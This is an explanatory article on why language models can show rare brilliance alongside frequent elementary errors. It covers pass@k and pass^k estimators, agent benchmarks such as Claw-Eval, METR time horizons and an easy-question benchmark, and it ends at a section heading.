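# Peak and reliable performance in large language models: why rare brilliance and frequent errors can coexist

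## What peak and reliable performance mean

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from an enormous body of text and then produces its own text, including answers, essays, software and mathematical proofs. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. By late 2026 the quality of their output varied too much for a single grade to describe. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes him as saying he found it "working with Claude". The next day the community around Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct (Lean community blog, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*,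 2026). Three days after that, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reported that models from several companies failed to correctly count the four coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture.

The proof is evidence of the best a model can do, and the mug counting is evidence of how often it is right. These are easy to confuse because they usually go together in people. For example, someone who can prove theorems can also count mugs.

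### How a model produces an answer

A model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In an example from The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, words like "deserved" and "expected" should get high probabilities after "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", and "grapes" a very low one. Training repeatedly hides the next word of real texts and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual word more probable. To write an answer, software picks a token according to the probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the next token, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

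The model normally picks the next word by a random draw, which is why one prompt can give different answers. Suppose it assigns 60% to "deserved", 30% to "expected" and 10% to "wanted". Over many runs, the sentence will continue with "expected" about three times in ten. The choice affects every later probability, since each depends on the words already there. In a mathematical problem, the model may be choosing between two first steps, only one of which leads to a solution.

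Whoever runs the model can tilt the draw with a setting called temperature. A temperature $T$ replaces each probability $p_i$ by

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T=1$ the probabilities don't change. At $T=0.5$ the three words in the example get roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at $T=2$ roughly 47%, 33% and 19%. As $T$ approaches zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a practical trade-off in which low temperatures give accurate but repetitive output, while high ones give variety and more errors.

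### Attempts, verifiers and kinds of error

An attempt, also called a rollout, trial or sample, is one run of a model on one task, from the prompt to the final answer. Peak performance is the best result a model achieves on a task over many attempts. Reliable performance is how consistently the model is right across attempts. Kelly and colleagues call these the ceiling and the floor. Researchers commonly measure peak performance with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and reliable performance with pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

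Whether peak or reliable performance matters more depends on the job. A mathematician looking for a proof can throw away a thousand bad attempts if the next one is good. A firm that has a model process its invoices overnight gets one attempt at each invoice and uses whatever the model produces.

Throwing away the bad attempts requires a way to recognise them. A verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects an answer, such as a proof checker, a software test suite or a human referee. Anthropic, which makes Claude, used two kinds of verifier to check an earlier result of Claude's about the zeta function, which is central to the Riemann hypothesis. Two of its mathematicians examined the work, while Claude and a third employee wrote a version in Lean for a computer to check. Many everyday questions take at least as much work to check as to answer, since a user who wants to check the number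 of mugs, for example, has to count them.

Some errors are hallucinations, which are plausible false statements that a model presents as true. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines the term more broadly, as fluent content that is factually inaccurate or has no support in external evidence. The broader definition is awkward here because a real discovery may also lack external support when a model first produces it. Other errors, such as a program that crashes or a summary twice the requested length, are not hallucinations. A model can avoid an error by abstaining, or declining to answer, for example with "I don't know", but this lowers the number of wrong answers without raising the number of right ones.

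### Across tasks, across wordings, across attempts

A model can succeed at one task and fail at another, and its success at a single task can vary with the wording of the prompt or between repeated attempts at an identical prompt. The unevenness across tasks, called jaggedness, has attracted the most comment.

The word comes from a study of management consultants. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, ran an experiment with 758 of them at Boston Consulting Group, giving some access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. On 18 realistic tasks that GPT-4 handled well, consultants who had it completed 12.2% more work and finished 25.1% faster. On a further task, which the researchers had chosen because it lay beyond GPT-4, consultants with the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct solution than those without it.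 Dell'Acqua and colleagues described the boundary between the two sorts of task as a "jagged technological frontier", since tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on either side of it. (What they measured, strictly, was people working with a model and not the model alone.)

On 25 July 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" to describe models that solve complex mathematical problems but give the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. He presented the phrase as his own coinage. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, replied with a link to the paper, and Karpathy answered that maybe he had come across it. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, describes the exchange and concludes that the paper probably inspired the term.

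Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, trace the observation behind the word "jaggedness" to Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that high-level reasoning took computers relatively little computation compared with basic perception. They define jaggedness as a mismatch with the human profile. People have uneven skills too, so a model with the same peaks and valleys as people would count as smooth. To measure the mismatch on a task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. By that measure Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above a human expert average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below the human average on a set of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was above average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47. Two tasks are only an illustration, but they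 show that the profile can get smoother while the peak rises. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the single scale. If machine abilities need not line up in the human order, the failure with the mugs is still a nuisance, but it doesn't contradict the model's strengths elsewhere.

Models also make errors when a problem is reworded but the task stays the same, or nearly so. Differences between what humans and models find hard can't explain these errors. The Yale Review describes a problem from researchers at Apple in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the five kiwis doesn't affect the total, which is 190, yet all the models the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant additions like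 this. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports a similar result for logic puzzles. The best of its 11 models came close to perfect accuracy on well-known puzzles but dropped sharply on altered versions. Prompts that asked for structured reasoning helped but did not close the gap. Those models are old by the standards of late 2026, but users still face the difficulty that *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes. Because a correct answer and a confident wrong one can come from prompts that look alike, users can't tell from a good average which answers to trust.

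Performance can also vary between repeated attempts at an identical prompt, where only the random draw differs. For example, two models might both average 90% on a hundred questions. Model A gets the same ninety right every time and the same ten wrong, while Model B gets each question right nine times in ten. An ordinary accuracy score doesn't distinguish them, but retrying helps Model B a great deal and Model A not at all. However, only Model A has questions that a user can fully depend on it to answer correctly.

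### Three candidate explanations

Arithmetic and selection may fully explain the contrast. A model that solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts will very probably solve it at least once in five thousand, and if a verifier picks out that attempt, it is reported as a breakthrough. Ordinary users see a single, unfiltered attempt. Failures are also selected, since people share the absurd ones, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had got wrong. But repeated attempts can't explain every peak. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one shot in May 2026. Selection could still play a part there, through the choice of which problems to publicise.

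Peaks and errors might also have separate causes within the same system. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes an example simple enough to understand. Bhatia trained a small model, with the same general design as the one behind ChatGPT, on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid to put them in order. The model solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards, none of which had been in its training data. But it failed on a board one move from completion. When given a board that was already complete, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move.

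The model fails on easy boards because of its training data. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of completion, so a million random boards would probably include none. Bhatia's program always took the most probable move, so the failures weren't due to random sampling, and a thousand more attempts would fail in the same way. The model had given its first wrong moves on the easy boards a probability of over 97%. The obvious remedy is to add easy boards to the training data, which, if this explanation is right, need not worsen play on the hard ones.

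Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, found a related pattern in small networks that learned to predict the next event in an artificial two-layer task. Their average error was tiny, but their probabilities were off by as much as 25 percentage points on specially constructed sequences. Tsiokos traced part of this to uneven learning of the lower layer and left some failures unexplained. Neither experiment used a large model, so they show that separate causes can produce the pattern, but not that they do so in Claude or Gemini.

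The remaining possible explanation is that the same mechanism produces both a model's new, correct outputs and its new, incorrect ones, so reducing errors would also lower peak performance. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) define innovation as the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data, and prove that, under their assumptions, innovation and hallucination are "two sides of the same coin". One strong assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) allow some unseen statements to be more plausible than others and still derive a "discovery–hallucination exchange rate". If large models work this way in practice, developers have to choose between fewer errors and higher peaks, which they would not have to do under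 the other two explanations.

More than one of these explanations may be true, since the error about the mugs and an invented fact may have different causes, but they lead to different predictions. If selection fully explains the contrast, the contrast should fade once researchers count every attempt. The success rate behind a celebrated result would be low, errors on easy questions would vary randomly between attempts, and a majority vote over several attempts would remove most of them. Errors that recur on every attempt, as in Bhatia's puzzle, are evidence against selection as the full explanation.

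If errors have separate causes, they should cluster, and there is some evidence that they do. In Humanity's First Exam, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. An intervention would be a stronger test, because fixing one cause, for instance by changing the training data, should leave peak performance unchanged.

If the same mechanism produces both a model's rare successes and its frequent errors, then changing the model to make fewer errors should worsen its best results over many attempts at hard problems. Comparing an old model with a newer one can't settle this, because the newer one may do better on both counts even if each faces the same trade-off. A model that answers less often will also make fewer errors and fewer discoveries simply because it answers less, so experimenters need to hold the amount of answering fixed, or at least account for it. They also have to measure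 the model separately from any verifier. A proof checker that discards false proofs reduces the errors the public sees without losing any true proofs, but this doesn't show whether the model itself could have produced fewer false proofs and just as many true ones.

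## How repeated attempts and long tasks separate the two

Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of succeeding at a task on any single attempt, and that attempts are independent, so the result of one has no effect on the next. The chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and the chance that all of them succeed is

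$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

With one attempt, the chance of at least one success and the chance of succeeding every time both equal $p$, but they diverge quickly with more attempts. Over 100 attempts, a model that solves a task 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once, while a model that solves it 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of succeeding every time. Both figures follow from $0.99^{100}$, which is about 0.37. With enough attempts, even a rare success or a rare error becomes almost certain to occur at least once.

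Pass@k comes from research on code generation, where a test suite can pick out the program that works. Lee's *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) credits the newer pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which models deal with simulated customers. A customer gets one conversation and can't choose the best of several, so consistency matters more there than the best result.

For a benchmark with many tasks, researchers calculate each measure for each task, then average the results. This order keeps information that a plain accuracy score loses. The table shows the results for Models A and B from the earlier example and for a Model C with the same average.

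| Model | Chance of success per attempt | Average | pass@4 | pass^4 | Reliability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| B | 90% on every task | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% | 34.4 points |
| C | 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | 99.9% | 70.5% | 29.4 points |

The reliability gap is pass@k minus pass^k. A buyer who knows only the 90% success rate can't tell whether to expect a gap of zero or 34 points. If the model is like Model A, the buyer would benefit from finding out which tenth of the tasks it fails on.

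For a given average success rate, the gap is widest when the model is equally likely to succeed at every task, and it disappears when the model either always succeeds or always fails at each task. So the gap measures variation between attempts, not jaggedness. Model A would have a gap of zero if it proved theorems and miscounted mugs on every attempt.

The contrast gets sharper at low success rates. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to average 33% over three runs per task. Succeeding once on every task gives a pass@3 of 100% and a pass^3 of zero, while succeeding in all three runs on a third of the tasks gives 33% on both. The 63% figure above needs the same caution, because a model's 1% success rate may be an average over a hundred tasks, one of which it always solves. A hundred attempts at each task would then still solve only that one.

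### Estimating the two measures

In practice $p$ is unknown, so researchers run a model $n$ times on a task, count $c$ successes and estimate pass^k from those counts. Substituting $c/n$ for $p$ gives $(c/n)^k$, which is a biased estimate, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment differs from the true pass^k.

Take a task that a model solves half the time, with three attempts and $k=3$. The true pass^3 is 12.5%. The attempts produce one success with probability 3/8, two with probability 3/8 and three with probability 1/8, so the estimate averages

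$$\tfrac{3}{8}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3+\tfrac{3}{8}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3+\tfrac{1}{8}\left(1\right)^3 = 25\%$$

which is double the truth. The reason is that $p^k$ curves upwards, so a lucky count raises the estimate by more than an equally unlucky count lowers it. For pass@3 the same shortcut errs the other way and gives 75% on average instead of 87.5%. Both errors make the model look more consistent than it is. In this example they shrink the reliability gap from 75 points to 50.

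The remedy is to consider every possible group of $k$ attempts among the $n$. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ such groups, of which $\binom{c}{k}$ contain only successes and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ contain only failures. This gives

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^{\wedge}k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Any $k$ of the $n$ independent attempts form a valid trial of $k$ attempts, so averaging over all such groups gives an unbiased estimate that uses all the data. If a model succeeds on 7 of 10 attempts, the estimate of pass^3, the chance that three attempts all succeed, is 35/120, or 29%. Cubing the 70% success rate instead gives 34%. The estimate of pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, is 119/120, or 99.2%. The method needs at least $k$ attempts per task.

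An unbiased estimate can still be very uncertain. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) uses the pass@k estimator, which it credits to Mark Chen and colleagues, and describes a task that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, solved once in 32 attempts. With a single success, the formula reduces to $k/n$, so the estimated pass@16 is 50%. If that attempt had failed, the estimate would have been zero.

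### Repeated attempts by agents

Much of the recent evidence on repeated attempts concerns agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in a series of steps. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models three times on each of 199 tasks. Most were office work, such as scheduling and retrieving data from several services, and some were professional consultations with a simulated client. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 82.4% of the tasks at least once and 70.4% in all three runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 82.9% at least once but only 57.8% in all three. Results varied between runs even though Ye and colleagues had set the agents' temperature to zero, so turning off the random draw doesn't by itself make an agent repeatable.

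A further experiment introduced random faults into the simulated services. At the highest setting, each call had a 60% chance of triggering an error message or a delay of a few seconds. On the office tasks, Opus 4.6's pass^3 fell from 70.8% to 56.5%, while its pass@3 fell by only about four points. The worst affected of the three models tested lost up to 24 points of pass^3, while pass@3 again stayed nearly flat.

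Ye and colleagues describe this as a divide between capability and reliability, but the formulas alone would produce much of it. If $p$ falls from 90% to 80%, pass@3 drops from 99.9% to 99.2% and pass^3 from 73% to 51%. The pattern reverses for a model that starts out weak. When $p$ falls from 20% to 10%, pass@3 drops from 49% to 27%, while pass^3 starts below 1%. A stable pass@3 alongside a falling pass^3 is therefore weak evidence that faults reduce consistency in particular. It mainly confirms that these agents started with high success rates on many of the tasks.

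Some failures in the same benchmark didn't vary between attempts. In one task, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang", and the contact list has three people of that name. Nine of the 14 models scored zero on all three attempts because they wrote to one of the Zhangs without asking which was meant. In another task, the to-do list has items due on days that the calendar shows as full, and no model passed on any attempt. Across all the office tasks, the model failed all three attempts in 648 of the 2,254 model-task pairs. Three attempts are too few to show that a model could never pass a task, but the Zhang failures look much more like Model A's than Model B's.

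The gap between pass@3 and pass^3 is wider for newer models in the benchmark. From Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, pass@3 on the office tasks rose from 80.8% to 91.3%, while pass^3 rose from 70.8% to 75.2%. OpenAI's models changed similarly, with the gap growing from 15.6 points for GPT-5.4 to 21.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer models solve more tasks every time, but the number they solve only sometimes has grown by more.

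These scores depend on the whole set-up, not just the model. When Ye and colleagues let Gemini 3.1 Pro reason at length before acting, its pass^3 rose from 32.3% to 55.9%, but the same change barely affected GPT-5.4. Huang and colleagues tested five models in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and context) and found that the same change of harness could help one model and hurt another.

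With repeated attempts, a small model can exceed or nearly match a stronger model's single-attempt score. Suvarna and colleagues gave three models 32 attempts each at tasks carried out by typing commands to a computer, such as repairing code or configuring a service. Two were small enough to run on a consumer device, and the third, GLM-5.2, was one of the strongest models with downloadable weights. On TBLite, a benchmark of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 solved 72.8% on a single attempt. Tmax-9B, the small model with the better single-attempt score, solved 55.1% on one attempt and 84.0% with 32. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a harder set of 89 tasks, Tmax-9B solved 61.8% with 32 attempts, just short of the 62.3% that GLM-5.2 solved on one.

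When the larger model also had 32 attempts, it reached 92.0% on TBLite, and its lead shrank from 17.7 points to 8.0. GLM-5.2 solved one task in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B never solved it. Retries helped the small models mostly on tasks where they already had some chance of success.

In these comparisons, the benchmark's own tests identified the successful attempts. Much of the gain disappeared when a model had to choose among Qwen3.5-9B's 32 attempts by reading their records. At least one attempt succeeded on 85.0% of the TBLite tasks, but GLM-5.2 picked a successful one on 64.6% and Qwen3.5-9B itself on 54.2%, compared with 42.0% for choosing at random.

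### Errors over a long task

A single attempt can involve many chances to fail. If a task has $m$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $q$, and any failure ruins the result, the whole task succeeds with probability $q^m$. This is the formula for pass^k with steps in place of attempts. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time. Raising that to 90% would require about 99.9% per step, which means cutting the error rate per step by nearly nine tenths.

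The philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to agents in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), using data from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR has each model attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to its success rate as tasks get longer. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to do it, which is usually much longer than the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. An 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed 80% of the time.

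Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance. If the failure rate is $\lambda$, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and the horizons are

$$T_{50}=\frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}, \qquad T_{80}=\frac{\ln 1.25}{\lambda}, \qquad \frac{T_{50}}{T_{80}}\approx 3.1$$

The ratio doesn't depend on $\lambda$, so under this hypothesis a better model has longer horizons but the same proportion between them.

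METR's estimates don't fit that proportion very well. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes, a ratio of nearly 14. The second ratio is less certain, because METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method in March. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, the low end of that interval is about five times the original 80% figure.

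The simplest explanation for the high ratios is that tasks of equal length aren't equally hard for a model. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 100 hours. Its 80% horizon is then about 44 minutes and its 50% horizon is nearly five hours. The ratio is almost seven, even though each task has a constant failure rate. Any mixture of different constant rates gives a ratio above 3.1.

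METR's own data support this explanation. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six runs per task. If each of these tasks had been a coin flip, all six runs would have agreed on only about 3% of them. Six attempts per task would solve about two thirds of the tasks at least once, compared with 98% if every task were a coin flip. A 50% success rate on long tasks therefore reflects partly unreliability and partly jaggedness.

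The difference matters a great deal for anyone who wants high reliability. A constant failure rate puts GPT-5's 99% horizon at about two minutes. METR instead fits a logistic curve, which has the form

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/T_{50})^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls with length. Choosing $\beta$ to match GPT-5's two published horizons puts its 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, on the grounds that they would require many more very short tasks and would depend too heavily on choices of method.

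Human working time is an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models was nearly flat across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. This also counts against the simple version of the hypothesis, because a constant failure rate per human minute would make a 30-minute task much riskier than a two-minute one. The flat stretch also makes GPT-5's 25-minute figure rather sensitive, since a small improvement in ability can lengthen the horizon considerably within that range.

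The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the variation between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the rate at which horizons double hardly changed. An error that multiplied all the times by the same factor would not change the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, so this uncertainty doesn't help defend the 3.1 figure.

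Measured horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. METR had already warned that its tasks are much cleaner than most real jobs, and that its older task set couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when one of these tasks required models to design new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

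### Errors that agents repair

The formula $q^m$ assumes that any error fails the task, but agents can fix most of their mistakes, as people do. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of those errors, its effective failure rate is 0.1% per step, and it completes a 100-step task 90% of the time instead of 37%. Repair at a constant rate lengthens all the horizons by the same factor, so it can't explain the ratios greater than 3.1. It does undermine the argument that small error rates must make long tasks fail.

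Claw-Eval provides good evidence that a model can recover from errors during a task. Opus 4.6 made about 14 tool calls per attempt on the office tasks. When 60% of calls had faults and 70% of those faults were outright errors, fewer than one attempt in a thousand would have got through 14 calls to the services without an error. Yet the model passed all three attempts on more than half the tasks, so it must have been recovering from errors constantly.

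Those errors were easy to notice, though, because the service returned an error code. When Ye and colleagues classified the cases in which a model failed all three attempts without injected faults, failure to recover from a tool error accounted for only 8.2%. More often, the agent made a mistake that nothing flagged, either acting on an assumption without reading the data it had (21.9%) or making a call that went through with a wrong value, such as the wrong recipient (17.6%).

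Lee studied how such mistakes might build up, using results from the Toolathlon benchmark, in which 22 models had each tried 108 tasks three times. A typical task took about 20 rounds of tool use. Of the model-task pairs, 12.5% succeeded every time, 65.0% failed every time and 22.5% had mixed outcomes. The mixed cases are useful for comparison because the same model both succeeded and failed at the same task. For each task, Lee defined a "canonical path" as the set of tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families, and measured how closely each run kept to it.

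Successful runs stayed somewhat closer to the path than failed ones. The difference wasn't detectable in the first half of a run and appeared only around the three-quarter mark, which is evidence against the idea that one early mistake usually decides the outcome. Deviations also clustered. After a call to a tool outside the canonical set, the chance that the next call was also outside it rose by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%. So steps aren't independent, and here the dependence hurts the agent. Agents still usually returned to the canonical tools, and the clustering was weaker in successful runs, as one would expect if those agents were recovering.

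Lee calls the deviation a cause of failure, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. An agent that has already gone wrong for some other reason may start trying unusual tools, and this would also produce a difference late in the run. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved factor could cause both the deviation and the failure, and proposes an experiment to test this.

The same caution applies to Lee's suggested remedy, which is to restart the third of runs that have strayed furthest by the three-quarter mark. Lee estimates that this would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, but nobody ran the restarts. Lee assumes that a restarted run would keep to the path as well as successful runs do. However, a restart is another attempt, and by Lee's counts attempts in the mixed cases succeed about 49% of the time. At that rate, the gain would be closer to five points than nine.

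### Matching the measure to the decision

Someone who wants to know whether a model could help break into computer networks should look at its peak performance. An attacker can often retry easily, can tell which attempt worked because it gives access, and needs only one success. The right $k$ is the number of attempts an attacker could make, which may be far more than the evaluator made. At the usual 95% confidence level, no successes in 32 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of almost 9%. Even at 5%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 99.4% chance of at least one success.

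When a failure makes it hard to try again, a model's best performance over many attempts overstates the danger. A clumsy intrusion can alert the defenders, and a failed laboratory procedure can use up weeks of work and scarce materials. The relevant number of attempts, $k$, may then be two or three.

The floor is the better guide for work that nobody will check. Suppose an agent reconciles a company's accounts every night and succeeds 99% of the time. It will fail on three or four nights in an average year, and the chance of a whole year without a failure, pass^365, is under 3%. If each failure takes an hour to fix, the average success rate is enough to show that little time is lost. If a single failure could send money somewhere it can't be recovered from, the company should care about pass^365. A dependable check on each night's work, with a rerun after every failure, would let the company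 benefit from the ceiling again, except when the check accepts a bad result.

Time horizons need the same care, since the widely reported 50% horizon measures neither the best a model can do nor what it does reliably. Someone deciding which jobs to give Claude Opus 4.6 unsupervised would draw very different conclusions from a 50% horizon of half a day than from an 80% horizon of about an hour. Even with the hour-long jobs, they should expect about one in five to fail.

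## How often models fail at elementary tasks

An agent can go wrong at many points in an hour-long job, so a failure rate of one in five is a poor guide to how often a model fails at a single easy step. Humanity's First Exam, the Google DeepMind benchmark with the coffee mugs, measures this more directly. It has 544 prompts that most people find easy, and the model gives a single answer to each without using tools. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on it, from the most capable to cheaper, faster ones, and published the results on 24 November 2026.

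The prompts come in 136 families, each with a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. Others involve adding up money, manipulating symbols by a fixed rule or following a strict formatting instruction.

### Scoring a family of questions

On single attempts, the top five models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right. The main measure, family pass^4, is much stricter. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains that a model passes a family only if all 16 answers are correct, four on each of the four prompts. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 73.7%, and the weakest model 18.6%.

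Each model in fact answered each prompt six times. Kelly and colleagues presumably turned six answers into a four-attempt score with the unbiased estimator described earlier, which considers every group of four among the six. If a model gets $c_j$ of its six answers right on prompt $j$, its score for the family is then

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

A model that gets 23 of a family's 24 answers right scores only one third, because 5 of the 15 possible groups of four answers to the affected prompt avoid the wrong one. Counting only the first four answers to each prompt would give the same score on average, so the calculations below don't depend on which method was used.

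The matching measure of peak performance, family pass@4, is very lenient if, as Faisal's description suggests, a model only has to solve a family once. The top five models all scored 100% and even the weakest scored at least 98.5%, but on that reading, a score of 100% wouldn't show that a model can solve every prompt. A model that always solves three prompts in a family and always misses the fourth would get full marks on family pass@4 and zero on family pass^4, though its results never vary between attempts. The difference between the two measures, which ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points across the 18 models, would therefore mix variation between attempts with variation between versions of a question.

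Astra answers correctly on 97.8% of single attempts. If its errors fell at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time. It does so 92.4% of the time, so its errors must be bunched together. A set of 16 answers contains 0.35 errors on average (16 × 0.022), but only 7.6% of sets contain any, so those sets must average about 4.6 errors each. Missing one of the four prompts on every attempt would produce roughly that number, but so would missing all four prompts about a quarter of the time. These scores don't show which pattern is more common. If it is the first, a majority vote over repeated attempts at the same prompt would leave most of Astra's errors in place.

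Gemini 4 Carbon's errors are more scattered. It was one of the five models that scored 96% to 98% on single attempts, so its failed sets average fewer than four errors each.

Astra gets about one answer in 45 wrong. The headline score instead counts families of four questions, and a model passes a family only if it answers each question correctly four times. Astra fails about one family in thirteen. Press coverage has sometimes misread this score. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, treats each family as a single question and concludes that the best model gets roughly one easy question in thirteen wrong.

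The ranking is approximate. Kelly and colleagues calculated margins of error by repeatedly resampling whole families of prompts, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. This is sensible because a model that fails one prompt in a family is likely to fail the others. With only 136 families, a score of 92.4% could be off by four or five points in either direction.

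### Questions chosen because models fail them

These figures do not measure everyday error rates, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models get wrong. They started from elementary mistakes that had spread on X and Reddit, assembled a pilot set of 500 prompts and sorted the skills involved into 23 categories. They then wrote new seed questions for each category. A seed qualified only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. It also had to be simple, relatable and high in "shock value", meaning that a failure would look absurd in such a capable model. In all, 321 seeds met the criteria, and the final benchmark covers 20 of the 23 categories.

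Five models with four attempts each give 20 chances for an error, and one error is enough for a question to qualify. If every model has a 10% chance of getting a question wrong on each attempt, the question has an 88% chance of qualifying. That chance falls to 18% if the error rate is 1%, and to 2% if it is 0.1%.

Calculating an error rate for easy questions in general from these scores would require knowing how many candidates the filter removed. If it removed nine in ten, and Astra would have answered all of those correctly, Astra's error rate on the whole pool would be 0.22% instead of 2.2%. Even the whole pool would be a poor sample of what people ask, because its categories came from viral failures. Later versions of the question set may be more selective still, since Google is offering $50,000 in prizes until 15 December for everyday questions that current models get wrong. A lower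 score on a later version therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that models had got worse.

The models compare better with people than the benchmark's name suggests. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed question in the final set correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. Astra averaged 97.8%, making about a quarter as many errors, on questions chosen because people can answer them and models sometimes can't. The comparison is rough because Astra's average also includes the variations. If the raters' errors were independent, a rater would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. People's errors probably cluster too, so the true figure may be higher. The benchmark shows that even the best models aren't perfectly consistent, but it doesn't show that they are less consistent than people.

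### Reading pictures

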